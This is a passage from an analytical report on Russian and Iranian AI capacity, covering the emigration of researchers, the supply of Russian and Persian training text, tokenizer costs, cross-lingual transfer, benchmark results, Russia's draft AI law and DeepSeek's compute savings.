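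In May 2023, another Academy official said that Russian science had lost 50,000 people in five years (The Moscow Times, 2023). Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putins Russia Is Far From Over* cites this number in discussing emigration, but it seems to describe a fall in the number of people working in science, which also includes those who retired, died or took better-paid work in Russia. Moscow State University's rector reported a similar decline among young researchers. Russia had 71,000 researchers under 30 in 2010 and 53,000 in 2021, and the number with academic degrees fell from 4,350 to 1,750. This decline came before the war and reduced the pool from which an AI program could now recruit.

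The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Scientists Are Fleeing russia Like in the 1990s* (2025) claims that over 60,000 researchers left in six years, most of them physicists, computer scientists, astronomers and mathematicians, but it also puts the annual loss at about 1%. Russia has some 339,000 researchers, so losing 1% a year for six years would mean about 20,000 departures, a third of the claimed total. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing that Russian science is collapsing, so the 60,000 figure deserves little weight.

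Official Russian migration statistics undercount departures because people who leave often stay on the register. According to the HSE bulletin, 188 more holders of advanced degrees moved to Russia than left it in 2022, and 324 more in 2023. *Brain drain from Russia*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), describes pre-war research that put actual emigration at about six times the official figure. An undercount of that size could easily make a net loss look like a small gain.

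The bulletin also cites the number of Russian author profiles in Web of Science, a database similar to Scopus, as a sign of stability. The number of profiles linked to journals with an impact factor rose from 74,116 in 2022 to 96,428 in 2023. Russia can't have gained 30% more scientists in a year of war and emigration. Most of the rise was in the least-cited quarter of journals, which suggests that the set of journals with impact factors changed. The count also includes emigrants who list a Russian institution alongside a foreign one.

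### Why careful counts still differ

Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, gives a range of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists who left Russia but says the true number is almost impossible to establish. Dividing this range by the official number of researchers makes it comparable with the other estimates.

| Group | Period | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
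| Employees of IT companies (Shadayev) | 2022 | up to 10% |
| Developers on GitHub (Wachs) | February 2021 to November 2022 | 11.1%, or 8.3% above the regional rate |
| Scientists in ORCID (Novaya Gazeta Europe) | 2022–2023 | about 1.9% |
| Researchers in Scopus (Lovakov) | 2022–2024 | about 2.4%, net of arrivals |
| All researchers (Orlova's range) | since 2022 | 1.8–3.0% |

The three estimates for scientists agree fairly well. If all Russian researchers had left at the same rate as those with ORCID profiles, the country would have lost about 6,500, which is within Orlova's range. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because researchers with ORCID profiles probably have more foreign contacts and find it easier to leave than those without them, and because Orlova's range covers a longer period than the newspaper's count.

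Programmers left at a much higher rate than scientists. Many programmers already work remotely and can keep their jobs when they move, and they can find new ones without waiting for an academic vacancy. Most were also young men who might be drafted. A scientist may depend on a laboratory, a pension or a professorship that has no equivalent abroad. People who train large models resemble programmers in these respects, even if they have doctorates, so the programmers' departure rate is probably the better guide to theirs.

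The counts also define leaving differently. The minister's total includes people who still worked for Russian companies from abroad. Wachs's count includes them too if they changed their profiles. Lovakov's would probably miss an emigrant who kept publishing under a Russian affiliation. For an AI program, the relevant loss is the number of people who stopped working for it and stopped advising those who stayed, rather than the number who crossed a border or changed employer.

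### Returns

The president of the Academy of Sciences says that many of the scholars who emigrated in 2022 are coming back and that Russia no longer needs to fear a brain drain. In *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*, Goble (2025) contrasts this claim with Lovakov's study, which finds a continuing net loss through 2024. Lovakov subtracts arrivals from departures, so many returning scientists should have reduced the loss once they published from Russia again.

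Survey evidence also points to few returns. Mironenko's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* describes a survey by the research project OutRush of 8,500 Russian emigrants in more than 100 countries, 43% of whom worked in tech. Between summer 2023 and 2024, 8% went back to Russia and another 5% planned to do so soon, while 21% moved from one foreign country to another. OutRush's researchers think that about as many people leave Russia each year as return.

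Other analysts have estimated that 15–45% of emigrants returned. Both estimates could be right, because OutRush began in summer 2023 and missed people who left in panic in 2022 and returned within months. Those people would inflate a count of departures in 2022 but have little effect on Russia's workforce now. The minister tried to exclude them by counting only people who had not returned, but his figure dates from three months after the mobilisation, when many had not yet decided whether to return.

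Where people settled also affects whether Russia can get them back. Only 1% of the emigrants in Western countries such as Germany and the United States were considering a move elsewhere, but 58% of those in Georgia and 47% of those in Armenia had left or were likely to, often for another foreign country. Among the Russian programmers in Wachs's data with a known destination, 12% were in the United States, 9% in Germany, 7% in Georgia and 6% in Armenia. Someone with a good engineering job in California seems very unlikely to return, and has the best chance of learning how leading companies train models.

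### Heavy losses in a few laboratories

Orlova is less alarmed than most writers on the subject. She argues that this emigration, unlike that of the 1990s, has not exhausted Russian science, and that its effect on the country as a whole is insignificant. Western universities have few vacancies, and Russian applicants face visa restrictions and long security checks. In parts of mathematics, physics and chemistry, the best scientists can still get better working conditions in Russia than they could expect in the West. She says many who left in protest have gone back, but gives no number.

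Orlova runs T-invariant, a media project for Russian scientists at home and abroad that supports academic freedom, so she has no obvious reason to flatter the Kremlin. But her conclusion fits her policy advice that Western institutions should make it easier for talented specialists to leave, since that advice is more persuasive if existing barriers have kept many of them in Russia.

She makes an exception for some laboratories at top universities, where about 30% of the staff have changed affiliation. The paper gives no source for this figure, which may include researchers who moved from one Russian institute to another. But losses on this scale did occur. T-invariant's *How Russian mathematics lost to the war* reports that about half the professors at St Petersburg State University's Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science left Russia in a single year of the war. The mathematician Stanislav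 Smirnov had started the faculty with support from Yandex, Gazprom and other large companies, so it was a direct source of recruits for Russian AI.

A country can lose 2 or 3% of its researchers overall while one faculty loses half. The effect on AI depends on where the losses fall, and the evidence suggests that departures were concentrated in the places most connected to the rest of the world. Moscow institutions accounted for 23% of the scientists whom Novaya Gazeta Europe counted as having left. Among programmers with a known home city, 15.2% of those from Moscow and St Petersburg had moved to another country, compared with 11.7% of those from the rest of Russia.

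The closest thing to an AI-specific figure comes from the division of Yandex. Bloomberg reports that a new AI-focused company separated from the Russian business employs about 1,300 people in countries such as Finland and Serbia, while 26,000 staff and most of the assets stay in Russia. The 1,300 are under 5% of the combined workforce, and many are presumably not researchers. But Russia lost a whole organisation, including its working relationships, which is worse than losing the same number of people one at a time.

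### What the remaining researchers publish

A country that lost many researchers might still have enough. Publications at the leading AI conferences give some idea of who remains. Skoltech (2026) cites an HSE study of ten top-category (A*) conferences and says its researchers account for around 20% of Russia's contribution from 2020 to 2025. It also reports more than 300 A* conference papers from 2020 to 2026.

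These numbers imply very roughly 1,500 Russian papers over the period, or somewhat more than 200 a year. The estimate is loose because the two periods differ by a year and a "contribution" may be a fraction of a paper. Russia has a real AI research community, but it is small compared with the field, in which three of the largest conferences accepted over 12,000 papers in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) lists 5,290, ICLR (2026) gives 3,704 for its 2025 meeting, and Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* shows 3,260.

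Russia's research output is also concentrated. Skoltech says it outperforms the next Russian university by more than 27%, which would put that university's share at no more than 16%. Together the two could account for about a third of the country's output. Skoltech has kept its lead despite losing dozens of academics, its partnership with MIT and, because of US sanctions, the ability to work legally with Americans. This is good evidence that a strong institute can survive a large shock. Its partners include Sber, which builds language models and could draw on its researchers.

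In 2025, Yandex Research had 15 papers at the same three conferences (5 at NeurIPS, 7 at ICML and 3 at ICLR), or about one in 800 of the papers accepted there. Its topics include efficient language models and optimisation, both of which help a developer with few chips. Some of the work was done with universities in Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates and with the US company Red Hat. Yandex Research says its team is growing.

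Collaboration makes it hard to say how many papers are Russian. HSE University's *Публикации на конференциях A\* по тематике искусственного интеллекта*, a list of its AI centre's papers at A* conferences, includes a paper on a well-known method for compressing language models to about two bits per parameter. Dan Alistarh, one of the paper's authors, works in Austria. Such a paper can count towards the output of several institutions and countries. An emigrant who keeps a part-time post in Moscow would also add to Russia's total without being available to help with a training run there.

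A fall in conference papers would not prove that researchers had left the country. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) describes a series of physics conference proceedings in which Russian authors had nearly 6,000 papers in 2021, 1,023 in 2022 and 106 in the part of 2023 covered by the article. Emigration alone cannot explain so large a fall. Russian physicists had become isolated, and a Russian-born researcher in France noticed that meetings where he once expected a dozen or two Russian participants now had one or two at most.

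Isolation can cause some of the same damage as emigration, because researchers often share in informal conversation what their papers leave out. Contact with Chinese scientists may partly offset Russia's isolation. Orlova reports that Chinese scientists are now Russia's main research partners, and that the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology has signed over 35 agreements since 2022 in fields such as AI and quantum technology. Skoltech works on AI with Tsinghua University. Lovakov found no significant rise in emigration to China, so for now Russia seems to be gaining Chinese contacts without losing many people to Chinese institutions. University agreements give researchers opportunities to ask how to run a large cluster, though they don't guarantee that anyone will share that knowledge.

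### Iran's engineering faculties

The figures for Iran are less reliable and more alarming. Iran International's *Iran loses 1,500 top university professors in five years* (2025) cites Karan Abri-Nia, secretary of a professors' union, who says at least 1,500 engineering and technical faculty members left the leading universities. He also says a quarter of the 6,000 faculty members in key engineering departments emigrated between the academic years 2018–19 and 2022–23. A quarter of 6,000 is 1,500, so the two figures are almost certainly the same count.

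The loss comes to about 300 people a year, or 5% of the original faculty. This is six times Lovakov's rate for Russia, but the two are not directly comparable because Abri-Nia counted departures without subtracting new arrivals, and only in fields where emigration is easiest. As a union secretary, he may also want to draw attention to poor conditions, and the article does not explain how he reached the total. At the University of Tehran, about ten professors of engineering mechanics retired early to work abroad or took a sabbatical and never returned, so their dates of departure depend on how departure is defined.

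Iran's best-known technical university, Sharif, lost nearly 70 professors in three years, according to Ebrahim Azadegan, who teaches there. He also says "we lose one university professor every week". If he meant Sharif alone, that would be over 150 in three years, so either the pace had recently increased or he was speaking loosely. Some of the 70 are also among the 1,500, so adding the two figures would count those people twice.

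Azadegan says that Sharif has not found adequate replacements, partly because the state rejects qualified candidates. Security officials turned down one candidate with a Princeton doctorate over a photograph of him with other young people in an American café. He was the kind of recruit Iran most needs, someone trained abroad who was willing to return. Russia's universities also face political pressure.

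Engineering professors rarely run large AI training jobs, but they teach the students whom companies and state institutes hire, so their departure does the most harm later. A department that loses a quarter of its staff may keep publishing for years while the remaining professors take on more students and supervise each of them less. Iran still produces many scientific papers, so its research output can look healthy for some time after the people best able to train specialists have left.

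The only evidence on emigration from the technology industry comes from surveys and anecdotes. *Escalating emigration and the "drought" in Iran's IT industry* (Bizaer, 2022) reports a 2021 Iran Migration Observatory study in which 50% of people in the startup community, and 44% of students and graduates, planned to emigrate. Far more people plan to emigrate than actually do. The number of Iranian migrants worldwide rose from about 800,000 in 1990 to 1.8 million in 2020, an average of about 33,000 a year in a country of over 80 million. But people with the most marketable skills are the most likely to carry out such plans, and Bizaer says no clear data exist on how many IT experts have left.

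An entrepreneur in Tehran told Bizaer that his company of about 40 people went bankrupt after several key members emigrated. This shows how a small group can matter more than its share of the workforce, though he also blamed Iran's weak economy. Other professionals stay in Iran and work remotely for foreign companies. A count of emigrants leaves them out even though domestic employers have lost them, while it includes the Russians who moved to Armenia and kept their Moscow jobs.

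The shortage may harm a state AI program less than it harms startups. In 2022 the remaining top specialists commanded $2,000 to $3,000 a month, which only large companies could afford, and this priced smaller ones out of the market. A government that wanted a language model could pay a few dozen people that much. Higher pay would not bring back those who left because of censorship or security vetting, and Bizaer's interviewees mention politics as often as pay. All of these figures predate the war of 2026, so they don't include any academics and engineers it has killed, displaced or driven to leave.

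### The people who can lead a training run

Building a large language model takes perhaps a few dozen people with hard-to-replace experience, and a country with several competing developers might have a few hundred. These groups are too small to show up in any of these counts. If 100 such people left Russia, the national total of researchers would fall by 0.03%, and the minister's figure for IT workers would change by 0.1%.

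Applying the measured rates to a hypothetical group at least shows how much the departures could matter. Suppose Russia had 200 such people at the start of 2022.

| If they left at the same rate as | Share lost | Number left in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in Scopus, over three years | 2.4% | 195 |
| Developers on GitHub | 11.1% | 178 |
| Staff in the laboratories Orlova describes | 30% | 140 |
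| Professors at the St Petersburg faculty | 50% | 100 |

Even the worst case leaves many more people than one team needs. The German-English model described earlier had five people on its training list. If each member of such a team had a 30% chance of leaving, and they decided independently, the team would have an 84% chance of keeping at least three members. It could then train one or two replacements.

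Their decisions are linked, though. In Wachs's data, 11.5% of the programmers who left Russia went to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with 0.4% when Wachs shuffled the destinations at random. People follow colleagues, and employers sometimes move whole teams, as happened when Yandex was divided. One AI developer could therefore lose nearly everyone with the relevant experience while another loses nobody. Russia as a whole would still have enough people, but they might work for a rival company or not want to join a state project.

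The rate for this group was probably higher than for scientists in general. Those who left were more productive and better connected than those who stayed, computer science was among the worst-hit fields, and leading AI companies abroad pay far more than Russian ones. But Russia offered tax breaks to IT workers and firms, and many emigrants kept their Russian jobs at first. A loss of between a tenth and a third seems plausible, though the true figure could be higher. A loss of that size would weaken Russian developers and make it harder for them to run several ambitious projects at once, but it would not make it impossible to train a large model.

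Replacing these people will be slow. www1.ru's *AI Accelerates Science and Changes Education* (2026) reports that 113 Russian universities offered AI programmes in 2024, that these had trained over 23,000 specialists, and that almost 6,500 students would enter programmes for top IT and AI specialists in 2026. Both groups are far larger than even the highest plausible loss of senior engineers. But graduates gain experience only by working on large training runs with people who have done them before, and Russia has few such runs and few such people. Each run can produce more experts if Russia keeps a handful of capable teams busy. If a lack of chips or politics prevents that, even thousands of new graduates a year could fail to replace the people who left.

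A proper count would follow named individuals. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) does something similar for the world's leading researchers, using a sample of authors whose papers NeurIPS accepted in 2022. A better sample here would be the engineers credited on Russian language models before the war. There may be only a few hundred of them, and finding out where each works now would reveal more about Russia's position than another estimate of total emigration.

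The same exercise would be harder for Iran, because so few Iranians have had a chance to train a large model inside the country. Many Iranians with that experience probably gained it at foreign universities and companies, so counts of departing professors or IT workers don't include them. Iran's main loss may be the students who left years before they became experts, and persuading some of them to return is its best hope of gaining experienced people quickly.

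## Russian and Persian training data: measurements and experiments

Even a state with enough chips and a capable team can run short of text to train its model on. An Iranian engineer who returns from a foreign AI company brings experience but doesn't increase the amount of Persian text. The shortage is a much bigger problem for Iran than for Russia. In one of the largest public collections of web text, Russian has more words than any language except English, while Persian has only slightly more than Czech.

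### How much text there is

Most public text for training language models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes how Hugging Face cleaned 96 of these copies, made between 2013 and April 2024, and sorted the text by language. The result contains 588.6 billion words of Russian and 39.7 billion words of Persian. English has a separate collection, FineWeb.

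Training calculations use tokens instead of words. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports FineWeb2 token counts for several languages, made with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer. Ukrainian, the closest of these languages to Russian, takes 1.9 tokens per word. At that rate, the Russian text comes to about 1.1 trillion tokens, close to the 1.2 trillion tokens of Russian web text that Sber's developers collected for GigaChat, according to *GigaChat Family* (2025). The Persian estimate is rougher. The Ukrainian rate per word gives 76 billion tokens and the Ukrainian rate per byte gives 59 billion, so 70 billion is a reasonable round figure.

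Russian makes up about 5% of the tokens in FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined, and Persian about 0.3%. These are shares of Common Crawl after cleaning. They are probably a little low, because Hugging Face removed duplicates less thoroughly from the English text.

Estimates for the whole web look different. OBDILCI, a project that studies languages on the internet, estimates that 3.75% of web pages are in Russian and 0.86% in Persian. But it estimates slightly more pages in Hindi than in Russian, while FineWeb2 has over fifty times as many words of Russian as of Hindi. A language's share of web pages is evidently a poor guide to how much training text a developer can collect. W3Techs, which surveys websites, found that Russian fell from 5.6% of sites in July 2022 to 3.8% in August 2025, and Persian from 2.8% to 1.1%. These declines don't necessarily mean there is less text, because the survey counts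 a newspaper archive and a one-page shop equally, and a language's share can fall while its amount of text grows.

HPLT 3.0, a collection that European universities built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, has 13 trillion tokens in languages other than English, compared with 4.9 trillion in FineWeb2. Oepen and colleagues compare nine languages, and eight of them have roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens in HPLT 3.0 as in FineWeb2. If the same is true of Persian, HPLT 3.0 has 100 to 150 billion Persian tokens. It probably has more than 2 trillion Russian tokens, but some of that text is repeated, because the team removed Russian duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls.

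Hugging Face tested three sets of cleaning filters on nine languages, which removed an average of 26%, 40% and 47% of the text (the sets overlap). Discarding this text mostly did no harm. On a scale where guessing scores zero, small Russian test models improved from 18.6 to 20.1 when the team removed duplicates, and to 22.3 when it also applied the filters. Repeating the documents that seemed best raised the score to 23.4.

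These tests included Russian but not Persian, whose filter settings come from an automatic rule. In some languages, collections that specialists designed by hand produced better models than *FineWeb2*, so an Iranian team could probably improve on *FineWeb2*'s Persian text. Native or fluent speakers read random samples of HPLT 3.0 and found leftover menus, cut-off sentences and similar debris in 35–45% of the Persian documents, but only 4–9% of the Russian ones. The real gap may be smaller, because such judgements are subjective. One reader of Czech marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another only 1%.

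Stricter selection leaves very little Persian text. *FineWeb2-HQ*, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, keeps 55.2 million of FineWeb2's 699 million Russian documents and 5.1 million of its 58.8 million Persian ones. If the Persian documents are of average length, they contain only about 6 billion tokens. It isn't clear that a team short of text should be so selective. When Oepen and colleagues trained Spanish models, the worst-rated text gave clearly worse results, but the best-rated text did not clearly beat a random sample, possibly because it was less varied.

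### How tokenizers raise the cost of other scripts

Most tokenizers start from single bytes, the basic units of stored text, and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair into a new token until their vocabulary is full. If the sample text is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Russian and Persian words stay in pieces. The standard encoding makes this worse by using one byte for an English letter and two for a Cyrillic or Persian one. The Russian word for "government", правительство, has 13 letters and takes up 26 bytes. A tokenizer that had merged the bytes into letters, but not the letters into longer pieces, would need 13 tokens for it, while the English word might need one.

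If a Persian document takes three times as many tokens as its English translation, processing it takes about three times as much computation, and the model's context window holds only a third as much text. For a state with few chips, this is as bad as losing two thirds of the chips that serve its users.

Newer tokenizers have removed most of this penalty. Gemma 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Dividing its token counts by FineWeb2's word counts gives 1.9 tokens per word for both Ukrainian and Czech, a related language written in Latin script, compared with 1.3 for French and Spanish and 2.4 for Finnish. The remaining differences seem to come mainly from grammar, since one Finnish word can express what might take three words in French. But every token in the vocabulary needs its own parameters, so a large vocabulary takes up much of a small model.

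Sber's developers built their own tokenizer, mainly for Russian, code and mathematical notation. They generated more than a hundred candidates by varying the mix of sample text, and preferred those that produced the longest tokens. A team that adapts an open-weight model normally inherits its tokenizer. The team can replace it, but must then retrain the parts of the model that depend on the tokenizer.

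### How much training the text can support

The Chinchilla rule works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the usual formula for training compute, it shows how much compute a collection of D tokens can support:

parameters = D ÷ 20

compute = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A collection of 2 × 10¹¹ tokens supports about 10²² FLOP, and one of 2 × 10¹² tokens supports about 10²⁴. Because the formula squares the number of tokens (D), ten times as many tokens support a hundred times the compute. An inefficient tokenizer can therefore make a language look much better supplied with text than it is. If it splits the same text into twice as many tokens, the formula gives four times the compute.

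For FineWeb2's 70 billion Persian tokens, the formula gives a model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 1/2,000 of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP available to the hypothetical state program in the earlier catch-up example. The 1.1 trillion Russian tokens support a model with 55 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1/8 of the program's compute.

A team can train on the same text more than once, though each pass teaches the model less than the one before. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study by researchers at Google and several US universities, model this with a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

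effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(P − 1))) ÷ λ]

U is the number of unique tokens, P is the number of passes, and λ sets how fast the benefit of repetition fades. Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier formula for repeated text implies a λ of about 0.065. At that value, four passes are equivalent to 3.7U unique tokens and ten passes to 7.8U. The compute limits below again assume one parameter for every 20 effective tokens.

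| | One pass | Four passes | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian (70 billion tokens) | 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Russian (1.1 trillion tokens) | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

With four passes, Russian text alone could use up the hypothetical program's whole budget. Persian text could use only 4% of it even with ten passes. Each additional pass would help less, because this formula limits the value of repeated text to about 16 times that of the original. For Persian, that limit is about 1.15 trillion tokens, roughly the same as a single pass through the Russian text. Doubling the Persian supply, as HPLT 3.0 may do, would quadruple each of the Persian budget shares but still leave most of the budget unused.

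A team can exceed these limits by training a larger model on the same text and accepting a smaller benefit from the extra compute. But in practice, developers usually train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, one pass through the Persian text would suit a model of only 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

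### Borrowing from other languages

A Persian-only model would therefore be small and weak, and even a Russian-only one would miss most of the world's writing on science and programming. Developers avoid this by mixing languages and count on cross-lingual transfer, in which training on text in some languages improves a model's performance in another. Even GigaChat's web text is 64% English.

Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments to measure it, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in over 400 languages. They trained some models on one language, some on two and some on many, and then measured how well each predicted unseen text in particular languages. Their formula treats foreign text as a discounted substitute for text in the target language:

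effective text = own text + Σ (τᵢ × text in language i) + τ_other × all remaining text

Here τ is the value of a foreign token relative to one in the target language. The repetition formula is applied to each amount of text first. Even a small τ can matter. If an English token were worth 2% of a Persian one, 5 trillion English tokens would add the equivalent of 100 billion Persian tokens, more than all the Persian in FineWeb2. A version of the formula that ignored foreign text failed completely at predicting the results of the largest multilingual models. With a term for the other languages, it explained 89% of the variation.

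However, τ can also be negative, because languages compete for space in a model. To compare pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on an equal mix of two languages. They recorded how many tokens such a model needed to match a model that had seen 42 billion tokens of the target language alone:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens needed ÷ 42 billion)

A score of zero means the mixed model needed 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 0.5 means it needed only 63 billion. The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training results. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't.

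English helped many languages, ranking among the five best training partners for 19 of 30, and Russian and Ukrainian helped each other about equally. But Ukrainian has less than a twentieth as much text in FineWeb2 as Russian, so it can add little to a Russian model. Persian is worse off because it mostly shares its script with Arabic, which has slightly less text than Persian, and with Urdu and Pashto, which interfered with every other language in the study.

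Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who wants to support four times as many languages, without doing worse in any of them, needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or 32% less text per language. Training takes 3.8 times as much compute, almost as much as training four separate models, so the benefit is in needing less data. For a developer who has run out of Persian text, needing 32% less is equivalent to finding almost half as much again.

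The study also compared training from scratch with continuing to train an existing multilingual model. At 2 billion parameters, the existing model gave better results until training on the target language reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Persian has only 70 billion tokens, so an Iranian team would do better to adapt an existing model. Russian has enough text to pass the threshold at this size, but the threshold rises with model size. By the study's formula, it would be about six times as high for a model with 32 billion parameters, or roughly 0.9 to 1.7 trillion tokens, which is about all the Russian text in FineWeb2.

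The experiment probably understates the case for adapting an existing model, because each language other than English made up only 1.4% of the multilingual model's training. A current open-weight model from a leading Chinese company is a much better starting point. A Russian developer that trains from scratch today gains independence and experience, but probably not a better model.

### Translated and synthetic text

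Machine translation can also supply training text. Oepen and colleagues used compact translation programs to turn high-quality English web text into 36 other languages and language variants, producing about 3.3 trillion tokens, an average of some 90 billion per language. They did not include Russian or Persian, but the same process would more than double the Persian text in FineWeb2. Small models they trained on the translations gave encouraging results on standard tests. The team still wants larger experiments, with more attention to the quality of the language, before recommending the method.

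Another method is to have a strong open-weight model write new text. Generating a trillion tokens with the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would take about 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the hypothetical program's compute budget, though generation uses chips less efficiently than training does. GigaChat's developers generated mathematics problems and programming tasks, solved each problem several times and kept those where most of the answers agreed. They then trained their model on this small set about nine times.

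The method suits mathematics because a program can check the answers, but text about Iran is much harder to check. A translated American web page covers the subjects Americans wrote about, and a Chinese model writing about Iranian inheritance law can only draw on what its training data contained on the subject, which may be little or wrong. Manufactured text can therefore improve a model's fluency and reasoning in Persian, but someone in Iran still has to supply the facts about Iran.

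Web pages may not be the best source for those facts either. News reports and sales copy are the most common kinds of text in HPLT 3.0, and a crawler can't read private conversations, where people write more like they speak. A state has an advantage because it can scan books and give its developers access to its court records, broadcast archives and school materials. None of these would supply trillions of tokens, but adapting a model to a country takes only billions.

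### Local and foreign models on Russian tests

If general ability carries over between languages and local knowledge doesn't, foreign models should do well on Russian tests of reasoning and science but worse on tests of the Russian language and Russian facts. Results on MERA, a set of Russian tests for language models, mostly fit this prediction. *GigaChat Family* compares Sber's models with foreign ones as of March 2025. Newer foreign models have long since come out, but the pattern is still informative.

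| Model | MERA total | General knowledge | School-leaving exam in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.2% | 89.0% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 88.2% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.5% | 86.8% | 43.3% |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 67.0% | 86.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.1% | 84.9% | 32.0% |
| People | 85.2% | 79.6% | 70.1% |

All six models score within about four points of each other on general knowledge, and all beat the human score. On the school-leaving exam, which tests grammar, spelling and usage, their scores span 26 points. GigaChat ranks first on the exam but fifth on general knowledge. American and Chinese developers had apparently given their models nearly everything they needed to answer general questions in Russian, without making Russia a priority.

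GigaChat's total score may somewhat overstate its ability. On a MERA test of arithmetic with altered rules, Sber's small open model scored 85%, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 72% for DeepSeek-V3. A model of that size is very unlikely to be better at arithmetic than those two. It is more likely that Sber had trained it on similar exercises.

A comparison of smaller models shows how much adaptation can achieve. A Russian company made T-lite by adapting one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, while Sber trained GigaChat-A3B from scratch. RuBQ is a set of factual questions, mostly from Russian online quizzes.

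| Model | MMLU in English | MMLU in Russian | RuBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.0% | 63.2% | 37.3% |
| T-lite | 71.8% | 62.6% | 58.3% |
| GigaChat-A3B 1.5 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 68.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |

GigaChat's MMLU score drops only 5 points when the questions are in Russian, compared with 8 for Qwen and 11 for Llama. But Qwen starts far enough ahead to still beat GigaChat in Russian. On the RuBQ quiz questions, GigaChat leads Qwen by 31 points. Adaptation closed about two thirds of that gap for T-lite and barely changed its MMLU scores. RuBQ scores depend on more than knowledge, since the much stronger GigaChat 2 Pro scored slightly lower than the small model, but a 31-point gap is still too large to dismiss.

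A similar comparison for Persian should show a larger gap on local questions, because foreign developers have about a sixteenth as much Persian text as Russian text to learn from. The result would depend heavily on the test, because many multilingual tests are translated from English, and a model can do well on a Persian translation without knowing anything about Iran. Questions from Iranian school exams, law courses or everyday speech would be a fairer test of what a local developer adds.

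Some local knowledge doesn't need to be in the model. A legal assistant can look up the relevant statute in a database before answering, which is also safer when the law changes. Retrieval works much less well for idiom, humour and tone, which affect every sentence a model writes. A state needs native speakers to write and grade examples of these during post-training. Russia and Iran have plenty of educated native speakers, so this is one of the few inputs they can obtain more easily than an American company.

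### Russia's dropped data rule

In March 2026, the Russian government circulated a draft AI law that would have made data much scarcer for Russian developers. To qualify for official status as a "sovereign" or "national" model, a system would have had to be trained exclusively on data of Russian origin. Companies objected that no existing Russian model met all the criteria, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that the June version dropped the data requirement, along with a rule that only Russian citizens could develop such models.

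The original rule would have done more damage than the size of the Russian web suggests. By the calculation above, 1.1 trillion tokens are enough for a fairly large training run if the developer repeats them. But "Russian origin" is narrower than "in Russian", since people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany also write in Russian. A strict reading would also have excluded most of the world's public code and scientific papers, and anything a foreign model had generated. Losing the text that teaches general ability would have left developers with text that teaches Russian, which GigaChat already handled better than its foreign competitors.

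The June draft still requires models with official status to process requests and store data in Russia, and to comply with Russian law and "moral and spiritual values". According to Izvestia, it contains no power to ban foreign models. Experts told the newspaper that many Russian AI services run on open foreign models such as DeepSeek's, and that a ban would have shut down working products.

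## Developers whose results do not follow their compute

Many of the foreign models that Russian services run on come from Chinese companies with far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. The models are good enough to use despite this, so compute alone does not determine quality. Other developers have had plenty of chips and still produced disappointing models. These cases are rough natural experiments on the value of skill, but the developers always differ in other ways too.

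### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before US export controls began in 2022. It trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy those controls. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) reprints the abstract of DeepSeek's paper, which gives the full training as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. The usual rule for estimating training compute gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released five months earlier, took over eleven times as much, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek nevertheless reports that V3 outperformed other open models.

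Factors other than skill explain some of that elevenfold difference. At a threefold yearly rate of progress, five months would account for a factor of about 1.6, which leaves about seven. V3 is also a mixture of experts, while Meta kept to a conventional design because it is more stable in training. Published estimates of how much compute mixtures of experts save range from twofold to twentyfold, so this design choice alone could explain the remaining factor of seven.

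Still, a team has to be able to make that choice work. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, uses 21 billion parameters per token, compared with 67 billion in DeepSeek's earlier conventional model. That is 69% less arithmetic per token, but training costs fell by only 42.5%. The chips must have done little more than half as much useful arithmetic per hour as before, presumably because they spent time passing tokens to one another. If that rate had fallen below about a third of its earlier level, the new design would have saved nothing.

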